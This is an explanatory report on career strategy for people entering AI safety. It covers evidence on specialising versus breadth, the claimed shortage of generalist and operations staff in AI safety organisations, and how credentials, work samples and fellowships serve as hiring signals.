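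Keeping the option to switch therefore adds almost nothing here, because she can switch anyway. If retraining takes two years, a wrong guess leaves her with 26, the average from specialising falls to 38, and splitting the first year is better. Even then, specialising at once is better if she is more than about 63 per cent sure which area will matter. Breadth therefore helps most when people are very unsure, expect to learn more soon, and would be slow to change course later.

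Some evidence suggests that specialising too early has drawbacks. *The Specialist Discount* (Merluzzi and Phillips, 2014) cites Ofer Malamud's comparison of two education systems, only one of which made students specialise early. Students with broader training did worse at first, but they found jobs that suited them better, which outweighed the early loss.

### When a field speeds up

Teodoridis and colleagues thought a field's pace might determine whether specialists or broad researchers do better. In a slow field, specialists use up the promising combinations of what they know, so people who can borrow from other fields have the advantage. In a fast field, new knowledge keeps arriving, and specialists can understand and use it sooner.

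The collapse of the Soviet Union gave them a way to test this. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government had largely stopped them from publishing abroad or talking to foreigners. When their work suddenly became available, it moved some subfields forward much more than others. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

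The researchers followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics before the Soviet collapse. Generalists had spread their work about as widely as someone who divides it evenly between two subfields, or more widely. Each paper counted as one plus the number of citations it later received.

The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, compares the groups' output after the collapse, adjusted for their earlier output. Broad mathematicians in the slower subfields are the baseline, at 100.

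| | Slower subfields | Faster subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mathematicians | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists produced about 43 per cent more than broad mathematicians in fast-moving subfields after this adjustment, and 22 per cent less in slower ones. Broad mathematicians in the fast subfields also lost about a third of their distinct collaborators, compared with those in other subfields. Some of their decline in output may therefore have come from other people preferring to work with specialists.

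This is fairly strong evidence, because nobody had chosen a speciality expecting the Soviet Union to collapse. The result held when the researchers matched specialists with broad mathematicians who had similar earlier records. It also held in Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs doesn't explain it.

But the Soviet results added to what specialists already knew. Teodoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a discovery that overturns a field's foundations could make specialists' habits useless. The broad mathematicians were still pure mathematicians, so we can't infer much from them about someone who combines machine learning with law.

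### What employers pay for

Most earlier research on hiring had found that specialists did better. Film actors who stuck to one genre found more work early in their careers, and freelance programmers with a coherent set of past projects got more jobs. Merluzzi and Phillips thought that focus helped these people mainly because employers had little other information about them. They expected focus to count against a candidate when employers screen people thoroughly, candidates have chosen their own experience, and specialists are common.

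They tested this on 2008 and 2009 graduates of a leading American business school, with 378 in the full analysis. A graduate counted as focused on investment banking if they had worked in finance before the degree, concentrated on finance during it, joined the investment banking club, done a banking internship and accepted a banking job. About 60 per cent of those who went into banking met all five conditions.

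In the 2014 draft, focused candidates were less than half as likely as similar unfocused ones to receive more than one offer. Their starting bonuses were over $20,000 lower, a large difference given that the median bonus in banking was $60,000. The final version appeared in 2015. *It pays to be well rounded*, from Tulane's Freeman School of Business, reports an average gap of $23,000 between specialised candidates and those with no exposure to banking before or during the degree. Merluzzi attributed the gap to supply and demand, and said that specialising can still help where specialists are rare or employers know little about a candidate's ability.

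However, the comparison includes only people who got banking jobs. A bank that hires a former engineer with no finance experience has probably seen something exceptional in her, and other engineers may have applied and been rejected. The researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and previous work, and found no difference in quality that could explain the gap, but interviewers notice things that aren't in a school's records. The study is better evidence about what banks pay people they already want than about who is most likely to be hired.

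Some employers may prefer moderately varied experience. Merluzzi and Phillips describe Ming Leung's study of freelance programmers, in which employers valued those with modest variety in their past work more than pure specialists. Programmers with erratic work histories did worst.

### Who reaches the very top

A recent review of 34,839 top performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields supports the case for early breadth. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) compared the very best with people just below them. The very best tended to have practised more outside their main discipline and progressed more slowly within it at first. World-class athletes had spent an average of nine years of their youth playing two other sports. Nobel laureates in Germany took longer to get their first professorship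 than winners of the country's highest science award.

The differences were moderate. Nobel laureates had been broader than other prize-winning scientists by 0.58 standard deviations, meaning the average laureate had been broader than roughly 72 per cent of the comparison group. The differences for athletes and composers were 0.51 and 0.39 standard deviations.

Early success is still a good sign. Athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as everyone else in their sport to reach senior ones. But these juniors are fewer than 1 per cent of young athletes, so most senior competitors come from the rest. Among young people and less exceptional performers, those who practise their main discipline more tend to be better at it. The pattern reverses only when Güllich and colleagues compare the best adults with those just below them.

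They suggest that people who try several disciplines may find one that suits them better, become better at learning, or run less risk of burnout and injury. They argue that the pattern isn't a statistical artefact, such as regression to the mean, because that wouldn't explain why the best adults had done worse when young than the adults ranked just below them.

How people get into the comparison group might explain some of the difference, though. If committees give national prizes partly for a long-standing reputation, the winners will include many scientists who became professors early. Nobel laureates would then look like slow starters even if an early professorship had no effect on anyone's chance of becoming one.

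The review is also weak evidence for someone choosing a career at 25. Much of the athletes' breadth came in childhood and adolescence, and the scientists' breadth included music, arts and crafts. Doing both football and gymnastics as a child is rather different from dividing two years between AI policy and interpretability.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Citations measure what researchers produce, but a bonus depends on what an employer has to pay, so a focused banker could be more productive than an unfocused one and still get a smaller bonus because the bank can easily find someone else like her. Güllich and colleagues studied what separates Nobel laureates from other distinguished scientists, which may have little to do with what makes an average researcher good.

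The pace of the field also matters. Whether breadth or depth helped mathematicians more depended on how fast their subfield was moving, so a study that averaged over all of mathematics could have found an advantage for either, or no difference. Neither of the other studies compared fast fields with slow ones.

People also need less breadth of their own if they work in teams. Unlike a chess player during a match, a researcher can usually ask a colleague to supply a missing skill. In the slower subfields of mathematics, specialists began working less with each other and more with broad mathematicians. Merluzzi and Phillips similarly suggested that firms may want broader recruits once they have plenty of specialists. So a team made up mostly of specialists can still need breadth.

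### A young, fast and small field

AI safety research moves fast, so the evidence from mathematicians is probably the best guide. An interpretability specialist can often tell within days whether a new technique is useful, while someone trying to follow five areas is still catching up on last month's papers. But a new generation of models can make a technique obsolete, which is more like overturning a field's foundations than adding theorems to it. This is a reason to specialise in a lasting question, such as how to tell when a model is concealing what it can do, and to treat any one method as replaceable.

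The burden that Jones described is lighter in AI safety, because the field is young and newcomers have less to catch up on. But AI safety research depends on machine learning as a whole, where the burden is heavier, so a newcomer will probably still have to choose which parts of machine learning to learn well.

The field is also small, so some topics may have only a handful of specialists. These specialists are unlikely to face the oversupply that Merluzzi and Phillips found among bankers, unless many newcomers choose the same topic. But a small field has few employers, so a specialist whose topic loses its funding may find no other employer for that specialty, like the engineer who has to take a job that is one-quarter technical.

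The banking study's findings probably apply least to research jobs. They might apply better to large fellowships, where organisers can compare hundreds of applicants with similar courses and projects. An applicant with an unusual background might stand out, provided she can also do the work.

### One deep skill and wide working knowledge

A common compromise is to become very good at one thing and learn enough about neighbouring subjects to work with their specialists. Careers advisers often call this being T-shaped. The engineer could become expert enough in evaluations to design and defend a new one without supervision. She would also learn enough statistics to spot a misleading result, enough interpretability to know when it could explain a model's behaviour, and enough about policy to choose tests that a regulator could use.

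Her scores in the earlier table show why this can be worthwhile. Suppose she could use the next few months to raise either her technical score from 9 to 10 or her management score from 3 to 5. The larger gain in management is plausible because beginners usually improve faster. More technical skill would add 1 to her value in a purely technical job and nothing if she founded an organisation. More management skill would add nothing in the technical job, but it would add 1 in the evenly divided job and raise her value as a founder from 4.2 to 7. But if she is sure she'll stay in technical research, she should keep working on her main skill.

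There is little direct evidence for this compromise. Teodoridis and colleagues excluded from their main analysis the mathematicians between their two extremes, whose results would be most useful here. The closest evidence is Leung's study of programmers, who were helped by a little variety but hurt by a lot.

AI tutors may make the compromise easier, because the engineer can work at a basic level in a neighbouring subject after much less study. But checking a model's answers still takes someone who knows the subject well.

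Some evidence suggests that deep knowledge becomes more useful when software supplies the breadth. Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age*, report that experts produced 11 per cent more creative solutions when an algorithm showed them a diverse range of information. With standard search tools, they did no better than novices. This is one study, and it measured creative solutions, so it doesn't show whether specialists or generalists will have better careers as AI improves.

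Someone who hasn't chosen a speciality could spend a few weeks on a small project in each of two or three areas, then commit to the one where she learned fastest and the work seemed most useful. After that, she should probably learn about a neighbouring subject when its results could change what she does next. For example, the engineer would have reason to learn about interpretability if researchers in that field found a way to tell that a model was deliberately failing her tests. Someone who hopes to found or run an organisation has more reason to work on her weakest skill.

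## Generalist and specialist roles in AI safety

In AI safety hiring, a "generalist" is someone in a non-research job that needs many abilities, such as a programme manager, chief of staff or founder. In research on careers, the word usually means a person with broad knowledge, like the mathematicians who published in several subfields. Often a person fits only one of these meanings. A researcher who has worked on interpretability, law and economics is a generalist only in the second sense. Someone who has run training programmes for fifteen years is closer to a specialist in that sense, but an AI safety charity might well advertise her next job as a generalist role.

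If the field lacks programme managers, that is a reason to get good at running programmes, which may take years of doing little else. People who confuse generalist roles with generalist preparation can wrongly conclude that the shortage is a reason for a researcher to divide her time between five research areas.

### The claimed shortage

The claim that AI safety is short of generalists is about jobs. Kairos and Constellation made it most prominently in April 2026, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. Kairos runs training programmes and supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation runs fellowships and a shared workspace in Berkeley. Senior people across the field had told them that the hardest people to hire were no longer researchers but programme managers, recruiters, communications staff, chiefs of staff, founders, and grantmakers, who decide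 which projects a foundation pays for.

Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. They found only seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 places. The seven cover journalism, entrepreneurship, communications, American and European policy, and running university groups, so they offer little training for future programme managers.

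This imbalance is weaker evidence than it seems, because training places are split between research and other work in about the same proportion as jobs. The same organisations estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work, a ratio of very roughly ten to one. There are seven or eight research fellows for every fellow in another programme.

The evidence from hiring is more direct. Kairos and Constellation report that many research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 from people who meet the core requirements of general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. They don't name the employers or give the number of hiring rounds, and they say in a footnote that they mainly mean jobs requiring more knowledge of the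 field than an introductory course provides. The figure therefore shows that few people who already know the field well apply for these jobs, not that good managers are rare.

They blamed the shortage partly on the lack of a career ladder. An aspiring researcher can take an introductory course, then a technical bootcamp, a mentored project and a full-time fellowship before she applies for junior posts. An aspiring generalist typically runs a university group and then hopes to be hired. Employers won't give an important operational job to a junior person with no track record, and she has few places to build one. A few years ago she could more easily have started her own project, but the field now has more institutions to coordinate with and fewer obvious gaps.

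Kairos and Constellation based all these claims on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They also had an interest in the conclusion, because the same post advertised their new programme for generalists, the Generator Residency. Kairos has since raised $50 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving to expand all its work over two years (Kairos, 2026). But Kairos also runs SPAR, the field's largest research training programme, so it had a stake in research too. An organisation that had found a real shortage would also probably respond by starting a programme like the residency.

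They argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that the field already has more good ideas than people to carry them out. They made no strong claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. They also thought that each additional researcher was adding less, especially outside the top 10 per cent, and that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work.

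### Two kinds of operations work

Hundreds of people apply for these jobs, but few can do them. Kairos and Constellation explain this by dividing operations work into two kinds. "Hard ops" covers work such as finance, law and human resources, which an experienced professional can usually do well without knowing much about AI safety. "Soft ops" covers programme management, talent management and general posts, where they think knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise. For example, a programme manager has to notice which opportunities are worth pursuing, and someone new to the field would miss many of them.

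Job titles don't reliably show which kind a post is. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* advertisement says a background in AI safety is a plus but "definitely not required", because the job needs an expert in hiring. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) calls for "real taste about AI safety research", since this person will find mentors and propose how to allocate fellows among them. Both jobs involve choosing people, but the second requires judging their research. The size of the employer also matters. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of published writing on hiring by people in the field, notes that almost every operations job at a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while larger organisations can hire a finance manager without it.

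Someone who wants to do finance or legal work can prepare almost anywhere, and will probably learn more from experienced colleagues at an ordinary employer than as the only finance person at an eight-person charity. She can still use those skills elsewhere if AI safety organizations turn out not to need her. An accountant with several years' experience should apply to these organizations after just a few weeks of reading.

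Those same years in accounting would be much less useful for a job running a fellowship. Helping to run a course or a conference for people entering AI safety would prepare her better, because it would teach her who works on what and which projects people in the field take seriously. She can start building this specialist capital in the evenings.

Senior jobs tend to need both experience and commitment to AI safety. Zurek reports that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce, and that employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who lack that commitment. Leaving one of these roles vacant can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers, because nobody has time to manage the growth.

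Employers disagree about whether knowledge of AI safety or professional judgement is quicker to learn. Some think a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while their judgement takes years to develop. If so, it makes sense to get experience elsewhere first. Zurek is less optimistic about fieldbuilding, the work of attracting, training and placing people. She thinks even a junior fieldbuilder needs a deep understanding of the risks, a wide network and good strategic judgement, and she couldn't imagine entering from outside without something like the six-month fellowship she did.

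### What research organisations wanted

MATS had asked employers about this two years earlier. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) used 31 interviews with senior people in the field to describe three types of researcher:

- Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new directions for research.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and decide what to try next.
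- Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

The term "Amplifier" overlaps with "generalist" as used in hiring, but a finance manager with no technical background might be an excellent generalist hire without being an Amplifier.

The table shows which types of people each kind of employer wanted in 2024.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
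|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organisations started with one Connector's idea and needed people to test it. The founders could handle management themselves until they had around 20 staff. Demand for Amplifiers therefore depends a lot on how many organisations are growing past that size.

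At the time, yams and colleagues thought Amplifiers were in good supply outside AI safety, and that organisations often hired them successfully with little previous exposure to the field. They also found that too few were entering the field to meet demand. Kairos and Constellation were less hopeful about outsiders' prospects in 2026, perhaps partly because their account drew heavily on fieldbuilding organisations, where knowledge of AI safety matters more than it does in managing a research team's schedule.

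MATS did another 23 interviews in late 2025 and found that the main bottleneck for technical organisations was senior researchers who could supervise others. Without them, employers turned away promising juniors who needed supervision, even when they had money to hire them. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Few employers had wanted Connectors a year and a half earlier. John Teichman, who did the interviews, thought the three types had held up well but the emphasis among them was shifting, though he hadn't formally checked the earlier predictions.

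A shortage of senior researchers and a shortage of generalists may partly be the same problem. A research manager can keep projects on track and help junior researchers plan their work, giving senior researchers more time for questions that only they can answer. Zurek lists research managers among the hardest people to find and notes that they don't have to be great researchers. Ryan Kidd of MATS, interviewed on the podcast Into AI Safety, called finding and training Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of fieldbuilding.

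Zurek's review also supports the claim of a shortage, but it isn't independent confirmation, because she took the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows and the two kinds of operations work from the existing discussion. She warned that much of her material came from a few prolific sources, especially MATS. She had been in the field for only four months and asked readers to check her facts. Her evidence varies a lot between roles. For grantmakers, she cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and some of them say they leave good projects unfunded for lack of time. She found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

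### Rejected applicants and the problem of access

Many experienced people who want these jobs think the obstacle is getting into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government, technology and operations. One employer received 670 applications for a special projects job. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round, rather than 0 to 5, looked immediately qualified to advance.

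Yet jobs stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. That caution makes sense for a four-person charity, but an empty post also leaves work undone, which matters more if the charity believes it has only a few years to make a difference.

A strong background doesn't guarantee good performance on the job. One organisation in the study found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. The interviewers had met most of the professionals through an earlier article about the difficulty of getting in, and people who were struggling were probably more likely to respond to it. So we can't tell how many of the rejected applicants would have done well.

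Zurek got a similar objection when she wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. When one reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no professional community or job title. Another commenter disagreed and said that the environmental, labour and voter registration movements have decades of experience in fieldbuilding, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. If that is right, employers may not be looking hard enough.

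People from outside the field sometimes find jobs in AI safety. The panel event *AI Safety Needs Generalists* included Joping Chai, who worked in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London. The event's organisers still described the route into the field as largely informal and heavily reliant on referrals.

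Employers can be short of people while a capable applicant gets rejected ten times because she can't show them what they are looking for. A shortage therefore doesn't mean that a job will be easy to get, though Richard Ngo saw graduates assume so in 2019.

### How much technical depth a generalist needs

Training as a researcher first and moving into management later might be safer, because a technical person has research jobs to fall back on. Most people in AI safety would also find it easier to trust a manager who understands the work, and amplifiers, as MATS defined them, can do research. Kairos and Constellation replied that research fellowships rarely produce generalists, and more often turn people who were open to other careers into researchers.

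The depth required probably varies by job. Davidson, who called himself a generalist in his reply to the April post, doubted that every role needs the same understanding of AI safety. In the 2024 interviews, several growing organisations seeking an Amplifier had found that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to look mainly for people skills and some familiarity with the field, since their existing leaders could supply the vision.

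The software engineer has strong technical skills and weak management skills, but she doesn't have to choose yet. If she joins the nonprofit's testing team, she could supervise a contractor or organise a small project within a few months. If the team then grows to 20 people and needs a research manager, she will already know the work and the staff. A philosophy graduate who is good at running events would gain much less from two years of learning to code, unless she wanted a job that involved judging technical research.

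### Whether the shortage will last

A shortage reported in April 2026 may end before someone who starts training now can benefit from it. Kairos reports that many more people have since begun moving from research into generalist work, and that MATS has started a track for founders and fieldbuilders. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, although many of the additional applications were weak.

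Because so few people do this work, the supply of workers could catch up with demand quickly. If there were 300 such jobs and the number grew by a third in a year, there would be about 100 openings. Four programmes the size of the Generator Residency would train enough people to fill them.

Demand is also growing. Kairos went from three staff in January to 12 and plans to have 18 by the end of the year. It was recruiting for ten roles, with base salaries for generalists starting at $105,000. But much of the money for this growth comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which provided the whole $50 million. Zurek thinks it probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. If it changed its priorities, many of these jobs could disappear together. Kairos is also automating large parts of its operations and screening, so routine administrative work may not grow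 as fast as the organisations do.

Short preparation reduces this risk. Kairos now estimates that the most promising people in its programmes take 5 to 9 months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of 1 to 3 years. This estimate covers only a select group, roughly the top tenth in SPAR's case, so most people should expect to take longer. Even so, someone who spends three months on a residency relies much less on the shortage lasting than someone who starts a two-year degree in nonprofit management.

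The Generator Residency is the most direct test of whether brief training can produce the generalists employers want. It ran in Berkeley from June to August 2026. Its 27 residents received mentors, a stipend and a budget for their own projects. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their work. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and spent most of his time on recruiting. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten AI safety managers about their difficulties and turned the findings into a series of management workshops. Two other residents organised a three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move into the field.

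Kairos and Constellation hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs in full-time roles within a year of the programme's end, so the result isn't due until August 2027. Kairos has already called the first cohort successful, without giving placement figures.

Most of the residents' projects involved recruiting, training or matching people for AI safety, and the need for this work depends on the field continuing to grow. If growth stopped, someone who had only run introductory AI safety workshops would have fewer job options than Handzel, whose experience of writing job descriptions and setting up a hiring system would be useful to almost any new organisation.

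## Credentials and demonstrated work as hiring signals

Someone with the skills an AI safety employer wants still has to convince the employer that she has them. The employer usually sees a CV, perhaps some code or writing, and a few hours of interviews, and has to guess from these how well she would do the job over several years.

### How a degree can help without teaching anything

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer learns only later how productive the worker is. He showed that a degree can help employers identify able people even if students learn nothing, as long as able people need less time, effort or money to get it.

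In his example, each worker in one group produces 1 unit and each worker in the other produces 2. Employers can't tell the groups apart, but they can see how much education each worker has. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

If the bar is 1.5, a less able worker who reached it would earn 2 but keep only 0.5 after the cost of education, so she does better by skipping it and earning 1. An able worker pays 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she gets the degree. Although the degree teaches nobody anything, employers then find that graduates produce 2 and everyone else produces 1, as they expected.

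Any bar between 1 and 2 separates the groups like this. If the bar is lower than 1, less able workers get the degree too, and employers can't use it to tell the groups apart. If it is higher than 2, even able workers don't bother. Within the range, raising the bar only leaves able workers worse off. If half the workers are able and nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both groups would be better off than they are with the bar at 1.5. With that bar, able workers would gain from signaling only if they made up less than a quarter of the workforce. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* explains that the information a signal provides may not be worth what it costs society.

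Real degrees usually teach something, and sorting people is more useful in practice than in Spence's example, where workers produce the same amount wherever they work. A charity that can supervise only one new researcher gains a lot by picking the right one. But some credentials work partly as Spence described. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, employers often see a quantitative degree as a sign of intelligence, even for careers that don't use the mathematics.

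Spence also noticed that an employer's beliefs can go untested. If people without a credential expect to be rejected and stop applying, the employer never finds out how well they would have done the job. An AI safety organisation that hired only former fellows could believe for years that nobody else was good enough.

### What predicts good performance

Psychologists have compared hiring methods by measuring how closely candidates' results on each one correlate with their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. For more than twenty years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most of these methods predict performance considerably less well than people had thought.

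The error came from a correction to the correlation between test scores and job performance. A firm that hires only the highest scorers will find little connection between scores and performance among its staff, because their scores are so similar. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier reviews calculated the adjustment from studies of applicants, then also applied it to studies of existing employees, who had rarely been hired through the test in question. About 80 per cent of the studies were of existing employees, so the adjustment was often much too large.

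The last column of the table converts the new correlations into percentages, which are easier to picture, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A method with no predictive value would give 50 per cent.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
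| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers in the same way. A work sample test asks candidates to do a piece of the job. By 2023 Sackett and colleagues had lowered their figure for cognitive ability tests again, to 0.23. Some critics think this is too low because it omits some corrections and doesn't account for job complexity. If they are right, the tests may be more useful for hiring researchers than the table suggests.

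Years of education had a correlation of only 0.10 with job performance in the 1998 review, and there was too little information to update that figure. The low figure isn't a good reason to ignore degrees, because it hides some of the benefit of education. People in the same job tend to have similar amounts of education, and an employer who hires someone without the usual degree has probably seen something else impressive in her. The hiring of exceptional outsiders complicated the study of bankers' bonuses in a similar way. The figure for experience also counts only years, so it doesn't show whether five years of building evaluations is better preparation than five years in an unrelated job.

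The correlations vary a lot between settings. Structured interviews have the highest average, but their correlation is probably below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. The equivalent figures are 0.23 for job knowledge tests and 0.21 for work samples, so these may be safer for a small charity that has never designed an interview. Employers can also combine methods. The average correlation across every possible combination of up to five common methods is 0.47.

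The most predictive methods tend to be specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues point out that candidates can improve at work samples and knowledge tests by studying, which is much harder with cognitive ability or personality. But these methods suit junior posts less well when the employer expects to teach the skills after hiring. A fellowship looking for promising beginners, for example, can't just test who is best at an experienced researcher's work.

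### What each kind of employer looks for

The table below combines hiring information from Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* with advice from 80,000 Hours. Roles differ a lot, even within one organisation.

| Employer | Usually needed | Also helps | What can replace a formal credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Strong engineering or research skills | Information security skills | Working code, fellowships |
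| Independent research groups | Ability to contribute with little supervision | Ability to mentor juniors | A self-directed project, a mentor's reference |
| Think tanks | Clear writing, knowledge of how policy is made | Technical or regional expertise | Published analysis, a policy fellowship |
| Government | For some posts, citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree | An internship | A fellowship or work for a politician, where the rules allow |
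| Operations teams | Competence in the job and, at small organisations, familiarity with AI safety | Senior experience | Helping to run a course or conference |

Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of frontier AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, though few programmes train people for this. For research jobs, what a candidate has to prove depends on the role. In a 2018 interview, Catherine Olsson of Google Brain said that research scientists had more experience of choosing and leading projects, while research engineers concentrated more on implementation. An engineer can use working code to show that she is good at implementation. An aspiring research scientist needs evidence that she can pick a good question, and that evidence often comes from a doctorate.

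Bilal Chughtai joined an interpretability team at Google DeepMind without a doctorate. He had left a doctoral program in cosmology after a week, taken a job that improved his programming, and studied machine learning on the side. He then did a series of fellowships before joining the team. This route was shorter than a doctorate, but it still required much more than a good GitHub page.

Independent research groups have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they look for researchers who can contribute without much help. A project that a candidate chose, finished and wrote up herself is better evidence of that ability than high marks on assignments someone else designed. A mentor can also tell an employer how often the candidate got stuck and what she did about it.

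Policy employers want a wider range of abilities. Zurek's list, compiled from five earlier posts, includes understanding how government works, writing for non-experts, getting on with people who disagree, and judging when a proposal has a chance. People learn many of these on the job, so employers often expect an internship. Unpublished data she saw suggest high demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. But the fullest public account of hiring in AI governance dates from 2023, and she was least sure about this part of her review.

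Public work can make up for a lack of experience at a think tank. Jeffrey Ding noticed that many people wanted to know about AI in China but few could read the sources, so he began translating Chinese articles for a newsletter, which reached 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor and has testified to the US Senate. The newsletter showed that he could read Chinese, understood the subject and knew what information other people needed.

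Some government requirements have no substitute. Spence distinguished signals, which a person can acquire, from indices such as age, which she can't change. Citizenship is close to an index, so someone without the required citizenship should check which posts are open to her before spending a year preparing for one.

Applicants for operations jobs that require knowledge of AI safety are at a disadvantage because most fellowships select for research skills. A good programme manager may therefore have no fellowship on her CV, and Zurek thinks personal connections are her most promising way to get such a job.

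### Fellowships as credentials

Fellowships became credentials partly because they help employers judge candidates. A fellow has passed a selection process that the employer didn't have to pay for, a mentor has watched her work for months, and taking part suggests that she cares about the subject. Zurek found in her unpublished research that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and noted that this makes them harder to get into than Ivy League universities.

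A programme's acceptance rate depends as much on how many people apply as on how many it accepts. If a programme with 30 places receives 1,000 applications, it accepts 3 per cent. If 1,000 more people apply the following year, none with a realistic chance, the rate falls to 1.5 per cent, but the fellows are no better. Some programmes also leave places empty, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a programme was full.

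Rejection is weak evidence too. Suppose a programme admits 3 per cent of its applicants using a method that predicts performance as well as the average structured interview, with a correlation of 0.42. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, it will admit only about one in six of the applicants who would have performed in the top 3 per cent. That is about five times as many as random selection would admit. Programmes that receive thousands of applications may do worse, because reviewers can spend little time on each.

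Programmes also look for different things, so someone MATS rejects may suit Astra, another fellowship. Zurek suggested telling candidates when they met the standard but were rejected for lack of space, and letting near-miss candidates go straight to interviews at similar programmes. This would turn some rejections into useful credentials and require almost no extra resources.

Selection also makes claims about graduates' success hard to interpret. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations in the field. If 24 of the 30 fellows in a hypothetical fellowship find AI safety jobs, but 21 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship's success rate is 80 per cent but it changed the outcome for only three people. Another fellowship might take 30 less experienced people, of whom only six would have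 found such jobs alone, and help raise that number to 15. Its success rate is 50 per cent, but it changed the outcome for nine people.

An employer may reasonably prefer to hire from the first programme, since more of its fellows were strong to begin with. An applicant should care more about how much difference a programme makes to its fellows' careers. The best evidence of that would come from comparing fellows with people who narrowly missed a place. Zurek says MATS's 2024 report points to a significant effect on alumni's careers, but she warns that MATS is prestigious and that other fellowships may place fewer people in jobs.

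Fellowships could also lose some of their value as signals. If more than 2,000 people complete research fellowships this year, one fellowship will no longer set a candidate apart from most of her rivals, and she may feel she needs two or three. This resembles a higher bar in Spence's model, where able candidates must get more education without becoming any better, except that a good second fellowship may also teach them something.

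### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler's move to OpenAI is the best-known example of someone getting into AI safety by showing that he could do the work. Much of what he had already done is missing from the short version of the story, in which a programmer studies for six weeks and gets the job. Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him for *PhD or programming?* about four months after he started.

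Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. Stanford then admitted him to a doctorate in machine learning, although he had almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks, partly because of a medical scare that turned out to be a false alarm. He also had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and no research plan he believed in. He took a couple of months off and helped a little with a project at an AI safety centre in Berkeley, then decided to apply for engineering jobs.

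His reading list of about 50 papers came from Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team he wanted to join, though 80,000 Hours later reported that he read 20 to 30. He and his housemate read one or two a day and picked a handful to reproduce. He sometimes spent 12 hours a day writing and debugging code. OpenAI offered him a job, and so did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI safety.

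Ziegler thought he got the OpenAI job mainly by doing well in the interview, where he had to show that he could quickly write machine learning code that worked. But he also said that to be considered at all, candidates need a background that makes the employer think they can probably do the work. He already had that from MIT and Stanford. The six weeks then prepared him for an interview very like a work sample test, the kind of test that practice helps with most.

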